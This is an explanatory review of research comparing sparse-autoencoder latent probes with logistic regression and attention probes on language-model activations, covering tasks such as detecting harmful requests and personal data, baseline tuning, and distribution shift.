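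## Probes on language-model activations against tuned simple classifiers

AI safety researchers also train classifiers on tables of numbers, but the columns come from inside a language model. As the model reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations, for example to detect whether a user means harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. The standard probe is logistic regression. In 2024 and 2025 several teams tried to improve on it with sparse autoencoders, and their conclusions depended heavily on which baselines they used.

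### Sparse autoencoders

In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, each layer has about 3,500 activations per token. A single activation rarely means much, because the model spreads a concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that re-expresses the activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$, most of it zeros, and then tries to recover $x$ from $z$:

$$z = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_2$$

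The function $f$ sets most values to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few entries of $z$ active (nonzero). These entries are called the autoencoder's *latents*. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 latents, of which an average of 114 are active per token. Many latents match a recognizable concept, such as living rooms or basketball.

With 3,500 activations and only 50 training prompts, logistic regression can separate two classes in many ways, most of which reflect chance patterns in those prompts. If two or three latents already capture harmful intent, a probe limited to a few latents has less room to overfit, so it might do better when data are scarce, some labels are wrong, or the test prompts differ from the training prompts. But $\hat{x}$ never matches $x$ exactly, so the latents lose some information.

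The first evidence came from a single task, recognizing harmful prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on prompts translated into other languages or written in code. A probe on latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one on raw activations. The team described the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

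### 113 data sets and four difficulties

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which they collected 113 two-class data sets. The tasks included recognizing spam, telling whether a headline ran on the front page, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the baselines did best.

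The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (a few combined columns that capture most of the variation), nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. The team tried ten configurations of each on every data set, taken from a grid for the first three and drawn at random for the other two. It selected the best configuration using a validation split, or cross-validation when there were 128 or fewer training examples. Ten random draws are few for XGBoost, which had eight hyperparameters, so a larger search might have produced stronger baselines.

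For the latent probes, the team kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The team chose the numbers of latents and the autoencoders partly using test scores on ordinary data, which slightly favours the latent probes.

| Difficulty | What the team varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without latent probes |
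| Unbalanced classes | Positive share from 5% to 95% | Toolkits with and without latent probes |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One latent probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered prompts, such as translations | One latent probe against logistic regression |

### Comparing toolkits

The toolkit comparison measures what latent probes add for someone who already has the five baselines. For each data set it works like this:

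1. Tune every baseline and choose the one with the highest validation AUC.
2. Record the test AUC of that one method.
3. Add the latent probes to the candidates and choose again by validation AUC.
4. Record the test AUC of the new choice and subtract the first from it.

Three invented data sets show how this plays out:

| Data set | Best baseline, validation | Best baseline, test | Latent probe, validation | Latent probe, test | Change from adding the latent probe |
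|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

On the third data set, a lucky validation score leads to the wrong choice, and the average change is zero. A researcher who took the higher test score each time would report a rise from 0.867 to 0.873, but users can't choose by test scores.

Comparing the latent probe with a single weak baseline can be even more misleading, because the probe's lead may disappear once the baseline is tuned. A method that usually loses can still be valuable if researchers can use validation scores to identify the few data sets where it wins. The toolkit comparison measures this benefit, but an average of head-to-head scores does not.

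This comparison puts the newly added method at a disadvantage, because every extra candidate is another chance for a validation score that is high by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared the best latent probe directly with logistic regression, and the latent probe still did worse on average.

With plentiful, balanced data, the selection procedure chose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, adding latent probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of difficulty. On the smallest training sets, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the team broke ties in favour of the latent probes. The results on these sets show that latent probes were no better on average, but they are weak evidence on whether validation data could identify the cases where such probes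 help.

With wrong labels or shifted test data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared methods individually. Latent probes did not help with wrong labels and often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation, because the French phrase did not activate it. Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite on their translated prompts. With only eight shifted tasks, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

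The team repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, except those on shifted data. Latent probes did well on a few data sets but again showed no overall advantage.

### Gains that shrank

The probes in the main experiments used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had instead used *max-pooling*, which takes the highest value over all the tokens in the prompt, for both the latents and the raw activations in their baseline. Max-pooling suits latents because a latent stays at zero until its concept appears. A raw activation doesn't track a concept in this way, so its maximum is not very informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly.

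They built a stronger one, an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens matter. If $x_t$ stands for the activations of token $t$, its score for the prompt is

$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Training determines both $q$, which sets the weights, and $v$, which sets each token's contribution. Suppose three tokens contribute 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and their values of $x_t \cdot q$ are 0, 2 and 0. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the score is 0.74, compared with a plain average of 0.40.

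| Latent probes | Baselines | Share of data sets where latent probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention probe, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The stronger baseline removed more than half of the wins, reducing their share from 19.6% to 8.7%, but the counts behind these percentages are small. The team describes a sample of 60 data sets, yet if the three shares have the same denominator, the only whole numbers that fit are 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop would then come from five data sets.

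Kantamneni and Engels describe two more reversals in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025). Latent probes had seemed to win on some very noisy data sets, but only when the researchers compared the best test score from each group of methods. When they chose methods by validation AUC, they could not reliably identify the better one.

The other reversal concerned finding flaws in the data. One latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The team first thought only latents could reveal such a flaw, but then ran the ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the regression also responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found such flaws easier to detect with latents, because public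 tools already describe what many latents respond to.

One result in the paper still favoured latents. A single latent seemed to detect grammatical errors that the labels in the CoLA data set had missed. Three language models relabelled 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels more often than logistic regression did. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. A coin toss would match the new labels on half of the sentences where the labels differed, and a classifier that had learned the faulty labels well would match fewer.

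### Probes for harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognize harmful requests. Some of the requests included *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. A shifted test set of 3,850 examples contained prompts from other sources and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training.

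An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

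The team also trained linear probes on $\hat{x}$, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the shifted set, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for new kinds of prompts. Further training on chat data reduced the gap on the shifted set to 0.039.

A baseline with an AUC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the experiment could show that latent probes perform worse than the baseline but not that they perform better. It does show that linear probes are a strong choice for this task. This experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though not to abandon them.

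### Whether a better autoencoder would help

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not make such probes generalize better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find a model's concepts. A DeepMind researcher answered that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap on such a task counts against the method whatever the cause.

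Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of people. The model ranked eight latents by relevance for each of three shifted tasks. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but this kind of pruning did not help on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

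Readers of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to its use of one layer for every task. A model may represent some concepts clearly only at another layer, and a baseline that combines thousands of activations can make up for this better than a probe limited to 128 latents. Someone who replied accepted the point but doubted that it would change much, and nobody in the discussion had tested this.

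Artificial data avoid part of this dispute, because researchers decide which concepts the activations contain. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary logistic regression detected the known concepts with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder design. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts in another artificial set-up, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Current autoencoders therefore miss many concepts that are known to be present. But the logistic regressions in *SynthSAEBench* trained on well over a million examples, so the result does not show how well they work when data are scarce.

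*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new type of autoencoder that clearly outperformed older ones on the SAEBench benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets.

### Results that favour latent probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, reached a more positive conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used activations from GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled latents outperformed probes on raw activations. However, the raw probes read only the last token or used max-pooling. The comparison did not include an attention probe, the baseline that had eliminated many of the wins in the earlier study. When extra computation is available, Tillman and Mossing instead recommend adding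 a question about the content to the prompt and then probing the model's raw activations.

The strongest positive result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. Latent probes found more of the personal data in real messages than raw probes or attention probes did, even after the developers tuned the attention probes extensively. Rakuten put the latent probes into use.

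Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller autoencoder, Japanese text and labeling individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Its autoencoder was also trained partly on Japanese, which may have prevented failures like that of the living-room latent. On English text alone, the latent probes had no advantage. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched them at finding each item's exact boundaries and did better under a looser measure. Goodfire develops interpretability tools commercially, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

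These results need not contradict the negative ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the studies differ in their activations, pooling, choice of latents, classifiers and baselines. It warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone.

### Untested conditions and other uses

The broadest comparisons cover two open models from 2024, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and mostly tasks with one label per prompt. They also do not test a case that matters for safety, in which examples of bad behaviour are very rare but normal examples are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced both classes together in their scarce-data tests, and their most unbalanced training sets still had 5% positive examples.

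Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained 13 types of probe, including latent probes, on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 normal ones. Using all the normal emails instead of an equal number from each class raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. When the researchers added artificial spam written by a language model, latent probes kept improving even at ten or twenty times the original number of spam emails, while some other probes got worse. Latent probes may therefore have an advantage, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and dishonest or deceptive behaviour may be harder to learn from so few examples.

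Autoencoders also have uses beyond classification. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before training any probes. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder method with a near-perfect score, but it too benefited from this correction. Marks sees more promise in using autoencoders to remove a misleading cue from a classifier when no labelled data isolate that cue. Autoencoders can also be used for *steering*, or changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders were not competitive at this, whereas *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.
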